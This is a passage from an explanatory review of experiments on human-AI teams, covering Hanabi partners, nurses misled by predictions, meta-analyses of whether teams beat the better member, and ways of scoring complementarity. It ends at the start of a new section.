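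Other-Play's training also assumed a partner who had likewise prepared to play with strangers. But human players usually agree on conventions before a game and review it afterwards. Hollnagel and Woods had held designers responsible for this kind of mismatch between the assumptions built into a machine and its actual users.

Siu and colleagues argue that dislike matters even if the score is the same, because experts are likely to be the first users of AI in many workplaces and their opinion will affect whether anyone adopts it. The dislike may also have damaged the teamwork. When players reported a low workload with Other-Play, it was often because they had become frustrated and given up on coordinating with it. Three games are too few to tell whether that would eventually lower the score. In a follow-up with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*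 (2025), measures of the program's behaviour predicted people's preferences better than game score did.

### A hidden human in place of the AI

Researchers can study how people react to an AI teammate without building one, by having a hidden person play the part. Human-factors and HCI researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) used it in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, with teams of three who steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, one up and down, and one the speed, and each had a different partial view.

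In ten teams, all three members were new to the task. In the other twelve, two newcomers flew with "Alice", an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer. An introductory video presented Alice as a state-of-the-art AI. Alice controlled the speed.

The all-human teams passed significantly more rings, even though Alice was an expert. Compared with newcomers in all-human teams, those who flew with Alice pressed their controls more often, spoke less, and had wider pupils, a sign of arousal. Alice pressed the controls about as often as the human pilots in the same role. The all-human teams' lead was significant on medium and small rings but not on large ones, and Qin and colleagues conclude that an AI teammate does more harm as the task gets harder.

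The way the runs worked casts some doubt on that conclusion. Each run had five large rings, then five medium and five small ones, and it ended as soon as the team hit or missed a ring, so only teams that had passed the first ten reached the small ones. Suppose one team passes any ring with probability 0.98 and another with probability 0.96. Their chances of passing the first five rings are 0.98⁵ and 0.96⁵, or 90.4% and 81.5%, and their chances of passing the first ten are 81.7% and 66.5%. The gap grows from about 9 percentage points to 15, although neither team finds the smaller rings harder.

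A hidden human lets the experimenter keep the teammate's behaviour the same and change only what people believe about it. This requires the same person to play the same role twice, once as an "AI" and once as an acknowledged human, but Qin and colleagues describe no such condition. They compared Alice with a third newcomer, so the effect of belief can't be separated from the effects of expertise, equipment (Alice used a monitor and keyboard while the others wore headsets) and the altered voice. They also ran the all-human teams as a separate first phase and excluded 13 of those 23 teams, mostly because of technical faults, but only 1 of the 13 teams with Alice.

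Belief is still a plausible cause, since one would expect an expert partner to help. But an expert in charge of the speed might also fly faster than two beginners can steer. The drop in conversation can't be the whole explanation, because the all-human teams were also ahead in runs where nobody was allowed to speak. Growing trust doesn't seem to have helped either. Participants trusted Alice more with each session, and by the third they rated it about as helpful as a human in the same role. Yet the gap in rings was not significant in the first session and was clear in the second and third.

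Even with the right comparison, a hidden human can't reproduce the errors of a real model, because an expert who plays an AI makes an expert's mistakes. The Thai system rejected blurred pictures that a nurse thought readable, and Other-Play ignored hints that a person would have understood. An experimenter who hadn't seen the real system would be unlikely to act out either behavior. Qin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to "the AI's limited adaptability to human behavior", but there was no AI in the experiment, so the phrase describes at most how a person trained to behave consistently played the role.

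### Nurses with a misleading prediction

Researchers can also study users and the machine's errors together. At Ohio State University, Dane Morey and Mike Rayo did this with David Woods, the critic of 1980s expert systems. In their method, Joint Activity Testing, people work with the AI on a range of difficult cases, on which its performance varies from good to mediocre to bad.

They describe their largest study in an article for AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with the AI's percentage prediction of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67%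 better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. A loss of 100% means participants could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger loss means they worried more about the patients in less danger.

When the algorithm gave a misleading prediction for a case that nurses found easy on their own, the nurses got it wrong too. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would not have revealed this. Their strengths seemed complementary in separate tests, because the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy.

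An average could also have hidden the problem. Take 60% as the gain and 108% as the loss, and suppose the predictions mislead people in one case in ten. The average change is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or about 43% better, even though the team does slightly worse than guessing in a tenth of the cases.

Annotations explaining a prediction made no significant difference, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

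Nearly all the participants were students, and no patient depended on their ratings. Experienced nurses on a ward might be less swayed by a bad prediction, but Morey and colleagues write that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

Because the losses were larger than the gains, one might think that bad advice has some special pull. A simple model of advice-taking shows that it needn't. Suppose a nurse's final rating is a weighted average of the nurse's own rating and the one the AI's prediction suggests, with a fixed weight *w* on the AI. Let *d* be how much higher the nurse alone would rate emergencies than non-emergencies, and *a* the same difference for the AI when it is right. When the AI has the patients the wrong way round, its difference is −*a*. The difference in the final ratings is then

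(1 − *w*)*d* + *wa* when the AI is right, and

(1 − *w*)*d* − *wa* when it misleads.

With *d* = 2, *a* = 7 and *w* = 0.24, the final difference is 3.2 when the AI is right and −0.16 when it misleads, which are respectively 60% better and 108% worse than the nurse's own 2. (These inputs are invented to match the size of the published effects.) When the AI misleads, the nurse ends up slightly more worried about the wrong patients, despite giving the AI less than a quarter of the weight. This happens because the nurse gives the AI the same weight whether it is right or wrong, which fits the group's finding that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions.

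Morey and his co-authors favour a different explanation, that AI assistance changed how the nurses thought about the patients. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If nurses are averaging, they need some sign of when to discount the prediction. If the red bar affects which vital signs they notice, they should probably assess the patient before seeing the bar. Sellen and Horvitz, in Communications of the ACM, note that whether people see AI advice before or after making their own assessment can affect their decisions in complex ways, and that they are unlikely to recognise the effect.

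### What each discipline supplies

Computer scientists supply the system and should also report which kinds of case it gets wrong and how often. Someone who wants to test nurses on misleading predictions has to know which predictions are misleading. Explaining the errors also often requires knowing how the system was trained. For example, Siu and colleagues point out that some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. A player would need to watch many games to work that out, and so would a psychologist studying the player.

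An error profile can also go out of date. A program trained on images from one region may do badly in another because the relationship between the images and the right answer has changed. This change is called concept drift. In 2022 the National Academies committee found that the US Department of Defense had no system for regularly checking its AI for drift.

Human factors contributes knowledge of the conditions in which people will use a system and what happens when it fails. Much of this knowledge predates current AI. Sellen and Horvitz cite a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. They also describe how airlines routinely inject faults into simulator training so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. Joint Activity Testing puts nurses in a similar position. The National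 Academies committee wanted human-AI teams to be tested at and beyond the limits of what the AI can handle, but found little research on how to design such tests.

Cognitive science explains how people weigh advice, and can suggest what they will do in untested situations. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua that Harvard summarises, recruiters with a visibly flawed AI spent more time on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with a better AI worked faster and delegated more. Making an AI more accurate may therefore make its users less careful, so a computer scientist can't assume that the team will improve as much as the AI did.

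The recruiters with the flawed AI learned its weaknesses, while the nurses failed to spot wrong predictions. Perhaps the flaws were more obvious to the recruiters, or perhaps ten cases were too few for the nurses to learn from. A theory of how people learn when to trust an adviser should predict which explanation is right, and an experiment could test that prediction by varying how obvious the errors are and how many cases people see.

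The disciplines overlap in practice. Beede is a user-experience researcher and published the Thai study at CHI, so the study belongs to HCI as much as to human factors. The slow uploads and the referral rule are also standard concerns in systems engineering.

### Could an AI team learn all this from user tests?

There is some merit to the objection that a good AI team doesn't need other disciplines because it can try its system on users and fix what goes wrong. Beede worked for Google, which developed the eye-screening system, and the team changed its protocol in response to what it saw. Siu and colleagues presented their work at NeurIPS, an AI conference, and discovered the problem with only 29 players and $350 in participant payments.

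However, Other-Play's developers had already tested it on people. According to Siu and colleagues, those participants played one game with each of two programs, using only two arrangements of the deck. The developers recorded the score and did not consider how experienced the players were. The program's average score with human partners was arguably the best published, and the developers found no sign that experienced players would dislike it. Siu and colleagues discovered this dislike because they asked about trust, predictability and fluency, largely with questions adapted from research on how people work with robots.

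In the other cases, too, the findings depended on the kind of test. If Google had tested the eye-screening system with nurses in a well-lit office with fast internet, it would probably have seen few rejected images. A trial of the nurses' AI that reported only average performance could have looked like a success.

Asking users whether a tool helps is not a safe substitute either. Morey and his co-authors cite a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed they had finished 20% faster.

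Morey and his co-authors say that Joint Activity Testing takes considerable planning and expertise, and costs more than automated tests of the AI alone. They developed the method, so they have some interest in saying it needs experts. But they are also writing software and a step-by-step guide to help people without much statistical training analyse the results. If these work, an AI team could do more of the testing itself, which would strengthen the objection.

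An AI team does not need to consult a separate department, but someone on the team has to know to visit the clinics, ask about predictability and include cases the AI gets wrong. That knowledge comes from human factors and cognitive science, even if the person who has it works for the AI developer.

We can't tell from these cases how much difference the extra knowledge makes, because none compares a project that drew on several disciplines with a similar one that did not. The National Academies committee cites a positive example from Singer and colleagues (2021), who studied successful machine-learning tools for clinicians and found that developers and users had shaped them together through repeated exchanges. This supports close contact with users, which a determined AI team could arrange by itself. The evidence would be stronger if Singer and colleagues had also checked whether the developers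 of unsuccessful tools had less contact with users.

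## Do people and AI together outperform the better of the two?

In the experiments pooled so far, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (augmentation), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (no synergy). Results varied widely, and some teams clearly outperformed both of their members.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues. They registered their plan in advance and searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. Each reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to work out how widely the scores varied. The 74 papers covered 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures, which gave 370 effect sizes.

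Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and her co-authors converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around their average):

*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>team</sub> − *M*<sub>baseline</sub>) / *s*

Here *M* is an average score, *s* is the standard deviation across the two groups, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for how small samples tend to exaggerate differences. Suppose the AI alone averages 80, the team averages 76, and the standard deviation is 16. Before the correction, *g* is −4/16, or −0.25. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same *g* can mean a loss of two cases in a hundred or a loss of ten, depending on the standard deviation.

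Compared with humans alone, the teams' average effect was +0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.74. Compared with the better of the human and the AI, it was −0.23. The second comparison came out differently for different kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Team against the better of the two (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
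| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Participants choose from a fixed set of options in a decision task and produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in a creation task. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, and 34 came from creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

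Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative work combines insight, which people supply, with a lot of routine filling-in, which AI can do. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those three was +0.22, but we can conclude very little from it because the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

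### Why it matters which partner is stronger

The largest difference in the table is between cases where people were better alone and cases where the AI was. Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate it with earlier experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, little better than chance. Together they were right 69% of the time.

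For every 100 reviews, people gained 14 correct answers by consulting the AI, but they would have gained 18 by copying it every time. The AI alone would have made 27 mistakes and the team made 31, so people must have changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

In a task classifying images of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. This time people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 images. Thomas Malone, one of the meta-analysis's authors, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that this is because people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

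That is plausible but still a hypothesis. The two tasks also differ in how easily a person can check the AI's answer. Someone who doubts a label can look at the bird's markings again, but rereading a hotel review may not reveal whether its writer ever stayed there. Nobody randomly assigned which partner would be stronger, so the pooled data can't separate these explanations.

Part of the reversal also follows from the definition of synergy, because when the AI is the better partner, the team has to outperform the AI and not just the person working alone. People gained 0.46 over working alone in the experiments where they were stronger than the AI, and 0.74 where the AI was stronger. In the latter experiments, the teams still performed 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

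### How well does the average hold up?

The results varied so much between experiments that the average effect of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular team. The statistic *I*², which estimates how much of the variation between effect sizes goes beyond chance differences in who took part, was 97.7%. The average doesn't depend on a few odd results, though. When Vaccaro and her co-authors left out each effect size, experiment or paper in turn, it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. The variation is a good reason to test each team rather than assume that adding a person improves on the AI.

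Publication bias may also have affected the results, because journals may prefer studies with positive results. That would make teams look better than they are, so it can't easily explain a negative average. One sign of such bias is that effects are larger in small experiments than in big ones. Vaccaro and her co-authors found no such pattern in the comparison with the better partner, but they did find it in the comparison with humans alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be an overestimate. Researchers may also have chosen tasks that don't represent how people use AI at work, and no statistical test can correct for that.

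Many participants were laypeople recruited online, and experts might do better. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 data, but in the same group's 2026 update, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Studies of crowdworkers may therefore understate how much AI helps people. It's less clear that experts working with AI would outperform the AI alone.

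A referee raised a more basic objection, recorded in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. People supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious errors, and an average score does not capture those. Even an error rate of 0.1%, the referee wrote, can cripple a software system. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, two of which are disasters, while a team makes 30 errors and no disasters. If a disaster does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the AI does as much harm as 218 ordinary errors and the team as much as 30, even though the team is less accurate.

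Vaccaro and her co-authors agreed, and also called for measures that weight errors by how serious their consequences are. But the objection holds only if people catch the disastrous errors. In the Ohio State experiment, nurses did not reliably notice when a prediction was badly wrong, so whether supervisors catch rare errors also needs to be tested.

### Did participants have a chance to learn?

To use advice well, people need to find out when it is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most experiments made this nearly impossible. They re-examined all 74 studies in an analysis first posted in December 2025. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were not told the right answer after each case. Only 10 studies gave this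 feedback in any condition, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

The average effect relative to the better partner alone was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The evidence for a difference is weak, because the interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.69, which includes zero.

The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the effect was −0.31, with an interval of −0.48 to −0.11. With both, it was +0.30, though this rests on only 24 effect sizes and its interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Where the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference. The 2024 analysis may have found no significant overall effect of explanations because it averaged cases in which they seemed to help with cases in which they seemed to hurt. Berger and his co-authors suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can check,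 case by case, whether the AI was right. Without feedback, a persuasive explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and his co-authors adjusted for each feature recorded in the original analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the result held. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

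Learning also has limits. In three studies with data on individual trials, participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals about it. This raises the team's score towards the AI's, but deference alone can't raise it any higher. To outperform the AI, people must learn which of its answers to reject. They also need prompt, accurate feedback, which they often don't get outside the laboratory. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow was a tumour, and for some patients may never find out.

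### Results with generative AI

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly tested classifiers and predate today's leading language models. The experiments might therefore be weak evidence about working with current AI.

In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published an update restricted to generative AI, which shares almost no studies with the 2024 analysis. Teams again beat humans alone, by 0.53. But only 54 of the 451 experiments had measured the AI alone, and in those the teams fell 0.35 short of the better partner (interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps the 2024 one, so we can't say that the shortfall has grown. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

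AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update. An AI from another developer checked the figures from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage and call this a sanity check.

The update largely refutes the objection that the pattern holds only for old classifiers. It is less informative about the latest models because it includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish. But if newer models outperform people at more tasks, the earlier results suggest that synergy will be harder to find, so the age of the AI studied is a weak reason to expect better results from teams using newer models.

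The new data also give some support to dividing the work, since teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task did better against both baselines. Vaccaro and her co-authors tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat this result as a lead for future experiments. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found that organisation also mattered in 1,482 sessions of data analysis. Adding collaborators could lower a team's performance when nothing coordinated them. Performance improved when teams had a shared memory and a rule that certain actions needed a named member's approval. An AI played the human members, so the study is only suggestive about real people.

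### A game in which the team won

In an experiment reported in Baek, Fu and colleagues' *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and AI together did better than either alone. In a classroom, 69 people played a game in which they decided each round how many units of a product to order for a shop. Unsold stock cost money to hold, the shop lost customers who found the shelf empty, and in one version some orders never arrived. Demand was based on real sales at the clothing retailer H&M.

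The players had help from a standard ordering algorithm, from a language model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash), or from both. Each person played the game with up to three products and had a different kind of help for each, in random order. The score is profit as a share of what a shop would earn by serving every customer and never holding leftover stock.

| Who places the order | Average score |
|---|---|
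| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person who sees both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

Averaged over the three products, the last arrangement scored 0.534 and the better of the two baselines scored 0.484, a gain of about 10%. The "human alone" in this comparison is a person using the algorithm, which is reasonable for deciding whether a planner who already has ordering software should also consult a language model. We can't tell how the team compares with an unaided person, because nobody played without help.

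Whether the pair outperformed the model alone depended on who placed the orders. The pair did better when people saw the model's advice and placed the orders themselves, but slightly worse when the model placed the orders and people only offered guidance.

Baek and her co-authors also asked whether individuals gained or only the group average rose. If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, the group average would beat both baselines even though no player beat the better of the AI's score and their own score without it.

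Each person played a given product only once, so nobody's score with the AI can be set beside their own score without it. But the two groups' scores do put a minimum on the share of people who gained. Let *F*<sub>a</sub>(*t*) be the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the AI's is at most *t*, and let *F*<sub>b</sub>(*t*) be the share who score at most *t* when working with the AI. Then

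share who gain ≥ the largest value of *F*<sub>a</sub>(*t*) − *F*<sub>b</sub>(*t*) over all *t*.

For example, suppose that for 70% of people, the better of the person alone and the AI alone scores at most 0.5, but only 40% of people score that low when working with the AI. Then at least 30% of people must score higher with the AI than the better of the two would alone.

The estimated minimum was 60%, 30% and 36% for the three products. But each product had only about 20 people in each arrangement, and the largest gap between two samples that small tends to be above zero even when there is no real difference. The average individual gain was 0.048 for the first product, −0.012 for the second and 0.022 for the third, and only the first was clearly above zero. The three gains average about 0.02, less than half of the headline gain of 0.05. The rest could come from people relying on whichever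 of the two was better.

The players' orders show what they contributed. In the version with missing deliveries, the algorithm kept counting lost orders as stock in transit, and the model sometimes followed it. Players noticed and ordered more. They also ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. The model could reason this way too, but did not always do so, and players could catch some of its lapses. A stronger model might detect the lost orders by itself, leaving players less to add.

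### What happens as the AI gets stronger

The gap between AI and human accuracy can be wide in medical diagnosis. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) reported a study in which its system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

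These results are for the AI and the physicians working separately. The study did not score physicians using the AI, so we cannot tell from it whether the pair would show synergy or even augmentation. The separation was stricter in an earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025). The physicians in that version had no access to colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

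The physicians were also not the ones who would normally handle the hardest cases. Park (2026), in the Korean news report *"Better Than a Doctor"*, cites the criticism that hospitals would pass such patients to specialists or a team. The cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would happen to real patients.

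We can still estimate what a physician working with this AI would be up against. Take 100 of the very hard cases, and suppose that the physician's mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's. The AI would be right and the physician wrong in about 53 cases, and the reverse would be true in about 6. If the physician always followed the AI, the pair would score 83. Choosing the right answer every time one of them had it would bring the score to 89, but the physician would have to pick out those 6 cases from among the 53 in which overruling the AI would be a mistake. If the physician wrongly overruled the AI in even one in eight of the 53, that would cancel the entire gain. (Discussion might also lead the pair to a diagnosis that neither had reached alone, which this sum leaves out.)

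If the AI were weaker, a physician who disagreed with it would more often be right, and a rough sense of when to overrule it might be enough. As the AI improves, people have to judge its answers ever more accurately just to avoid making the result worse. The referee who raised the problem of rare errors also expected that teams would seldom beat the better partner on average as the technology progressed, though people would continue to supervise it.

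An AI that is better than doctors at diagnosis is not necessarily better at a doctor's whole job. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in Science, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on reasoning tasks that included real emergency cases. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model was asked for a second opinion on the diagnosis. It did not make decisions in real time or manage patients. A hospital could leave more of the diagnosis to the AI and still need a doctor to examine the patient, notice what the record leaves out and agree on a treatment.

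Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Park. To test for synergy, the researchers would have to score diagnoses of the same patients made by the AI alone, by physicians alone, and by physicians using the AI.

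## How is the result of joint work scored?

The usual test of joint performance is whether the team shows synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call the test complementary team performance and write it as a score with two values. Let *L*<sub>H</sub>, *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>T</sub> be the average losses of the human, the AI and the team, where a loss is a number for how bad an answer is. Then

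score = 1 if *L*<sub>T</sub> < min(*L*<sub>H</sub>, *L*<sub>A</sub>), and 0 otherwise.

If a team estimates house prices, the loss could be the distance in dollars from the true price. When answers are either right or wrong, the average loss is the share of errors, so the team in the running example scores 1. But a team with no errors would also score 1, and a team with 21 errors and a team with 90 would both score 0. To find out how a team got its result, we have to look at individual cases.

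### The eight reliance patterns

Suppose the human and the AI are both right on 56 of the 100 cases, only the human is right on 14, only the AI on 24, and neither on 6. Alone, the human would score 70 and the AI 80. When only the human is right, the human keeps the right answer 8 times and switches to the AI's wrong one 6 times. When only the AI is right, the human adopts its answer 18 times and rejects it 6 times. The team scores 56 + 8 + 18, or 82.

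Campagner and colleagues sort decisions into eight reliance patterns, one for each combination of a right or wrong human, a right or wrong AI, and a right or wrong final decision:

| Human alone | AI alone | Final decision | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 56 | Both were right and the answer stood |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | The human dropped a right answer that the AI shared |
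| right | wrong | right | 8 | The human rejected wrong advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | Over-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 18 | The human accepted right advice |
| wrong | right | wrong | 6 | Under-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | The team found an answer that neither had alone |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 6 | Nobody found the right answer |

(Campagner and his co-authors use different names for some patterns. Their "beneficial over-reliance" is a person rightly following the AI.)

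The human rejected wrong advice 8 times and right advice 6 times, so the team's gain over the AI is 2 cases. The human accepted right advice 18 times and wrong advice 6 times, so the team's gain over the human alone is 12. Over-reliance and under-reliance each occurred 6 times, but at different rates. The human accepted wrong advice in 6 of 14 cases (43%) and rejected right advice in 6 of 24 (25%).

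Other teams could reach 82 on the same cases in very different ways:

| Team | Right answers kept (of 14) | Right advice adopted (of 24) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 8 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 82 |
| Nearly always follows the AI | 2 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 82 |
| Often ignores the AI | 14 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 82 |

A warning about the AI's mistakes might help a team that nearly always follows the AI's advice, but it could make a team that often ignores that advice perform worse.

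Campagner and his co-authors counted how often clinicians accepted or refused right and wrong AI advice in seven studies. In two of these, about 80% of the final decisions were right, but the mix of mistakes differed. Clinicians who looked for inflammation in the small bowel with a simulated AI refused right advice 350 times and accepted wrong advice only 61 times in 4,480 decisions. In the other study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the large bowel with a real AI tool. They refused right advice 251 times and accepted wrong advice 540 times in 10,580 decisions. Only the large-bowel study showed synergy, because the joint decisions were right more often than those of the endoscopists alone (77%) or the AI alone (73%). In the small-bowel study, the simulated AI alone scored 81%.

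To count reliance patterns, researchers must get the person's own answer before showing the AI's. All seven studies did so, but people who see the AI's answer first may behave differently, so the counts may not apply to a clinic where that answer is on the screen from the start.

People also change their minds without any advice. In the large-bowel study, the endoscopists corrected 245 wrong answers when the AI was also wrong, and changed 173 right answers to wrong ones when the AI was also right. If each question had only two possible answers, as the framework assumes, the AI had agreed with the endoscopist's first answer in all these cases. These changes produced a net gain of 72 right decisions, a fifth of the team's 359-decision lead over the endoscopists alone. Some of that gain may come from taking a second look at the video. A control group that answered twice without AI would show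 how much.

### How much synergy was possible?

A team that gains only 2 cases over its better member may have missed a large possible gain or had little room to improve. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) use two measures to distinguish these cases in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. The complementarity potential is the better member's loss, since a perfect team would remove all of it. In the running example, this is the AI's 20 errors. The complementarity effect is the part of that loss the team removes, here 20 − 18 = 2.

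They then divide both quantities. Let *b* be the better member's loss on a single case and *o* the other member's loss. The potential on that case is

*b* = max(0, *b* − *o*) + min(*b*, *o*).

The first term is the inherent potential, which the team can realise by using the weaker member's answer in the cases where it is better. The second is the collaborative potential, which requires an answer better than either member's. Over the 100 cases, the inherent potential is 14 and the collaborative potential is 6.

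The effect of 2 is the sum of an inherent effect of 8, from the AI errors the human corrected, and a collaborative effect of −6, from the six cases in which the human rejected the AI's right answer. The name "collaborative" is misleading, because the six cases that neither the human nor the AI could solve contribute nothing to the −6. Hemmer and his co-authors count any result worse than the better member's as "collaborative", so the measure combines gains from new insights with losses like these.

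The division is more informative when a researcher varies the conditions of the task. Hemmer and his co-authors expected synergy when one team member has information the other lacks, or uses the same information better. To test the effect of information, they asked 101 people to estimate the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI had each house's location, size and number of rooms. Some participants also saw a photograph of each house, but the AI received no photographs.

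| Average, in dollars | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Error, AI alone | 163,080 | 163,080 |
| Error, person alone | 251,282 | 200,510 |
| Error, team | 160,095 | 148,009 |
| Inherent potential | 42,995 | 61,970 |
| Inherent effect | 14,468 | 27,860 |
| Collaborative effect | −11,483 | −12,789 |
| Total effect | 2,985 | 15,071 |

The yes-or-no score would be 1 in both groups, although the $2,985 gain in the group without the photograph was not statistically significant. People with the photograph had more to contribute and used a larger share of it (45%, against 34% without the photograph). Both groups lost roughly $12,000 of accuracy by moving away from good AI estimates, but the total does not show this loss.

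In an experiment on differences in ability, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with the help of one of two AIs. Hemmer and his co-authors chose the images so that the AIs would be equally accurate, and each AI got 4 wrong. One AI had extra training meant to make it good at images that people find hard. With the ordinary AI, the team's error rate was 1.9 percentage points below the AI's own. With the specially trained AI, it was 12.1 points below, even though people also replaced more of that AI's right answers with wrong ones. On the full test set, however, the specially trained AI was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary one 27%, so we don't know which would be the better partner on the full set.

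### A stricter benchmark, and more than two members

Ferrario's *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* compares the team with the better answer on each case instead of with the member who is better overall. In the running example, at least one member is right on 94 cases and the team is right on 82, so the team falls 12 short. In Hemmer's terms, this stricter score is the effect minus the inherent potential, 2 − 14 = −12.

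Under this benchmark, a team that only chooses between its members' answers can't show synergy. Even if it always chose the better answer, it would score 94 and tie. Averaging doesn't help with yes-or-no questions either. Suppose a patient has a disease, and the human puts the probability at 0.6 and the AI at 0.8. Any average is below 0.8, so it is further from the truth than the AI's answer. The team would have to give a probability above 0.8, for example by treating the two opinions as separate evidence and multiplying their odds. Odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1 then make 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86.

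When a human and an AI both estimate a quantity such as a price, the average of their estimates can be more accurate than either one. For example, if a house is worth $300,000 and the human estimates $260,000 while the AI estimates $320,000, the average is $290,000, which is closer than either estimate.

The paper extends the score to larger teams by drawing the order of work as a tree. An assistant might combine their own estimate with the AI's before an expert sees it, or the expert and assistant might confer first and then consult the AI. If every step is a weighted average, either order can produce the same result. Suppose the expert should count for 50%, the assistant for 30% and the AI for 20%. The assistant and AI can combine their estimates 60 to 40, and the expert can then give the result half the weight. Alternatively, the expert and assistant can combine theirs 62.5 to 37.5 and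 then give the AI's estimate 20% of the weight. The paper is purely mathematical, and real experts may not adjust their weights this precisely.

The strict benchmark is more useful as an upper limit on team performance than as a standard the team must meet. A hospital can't hire someone who always knows which of two answers is right, but it can choose between the AI alone, which scores 80, and the team, which scores 82. The paper calls for rethinking experiments only if the strict benchmark is appropriate, at least where the stakes are high.

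### A person's ability with AI

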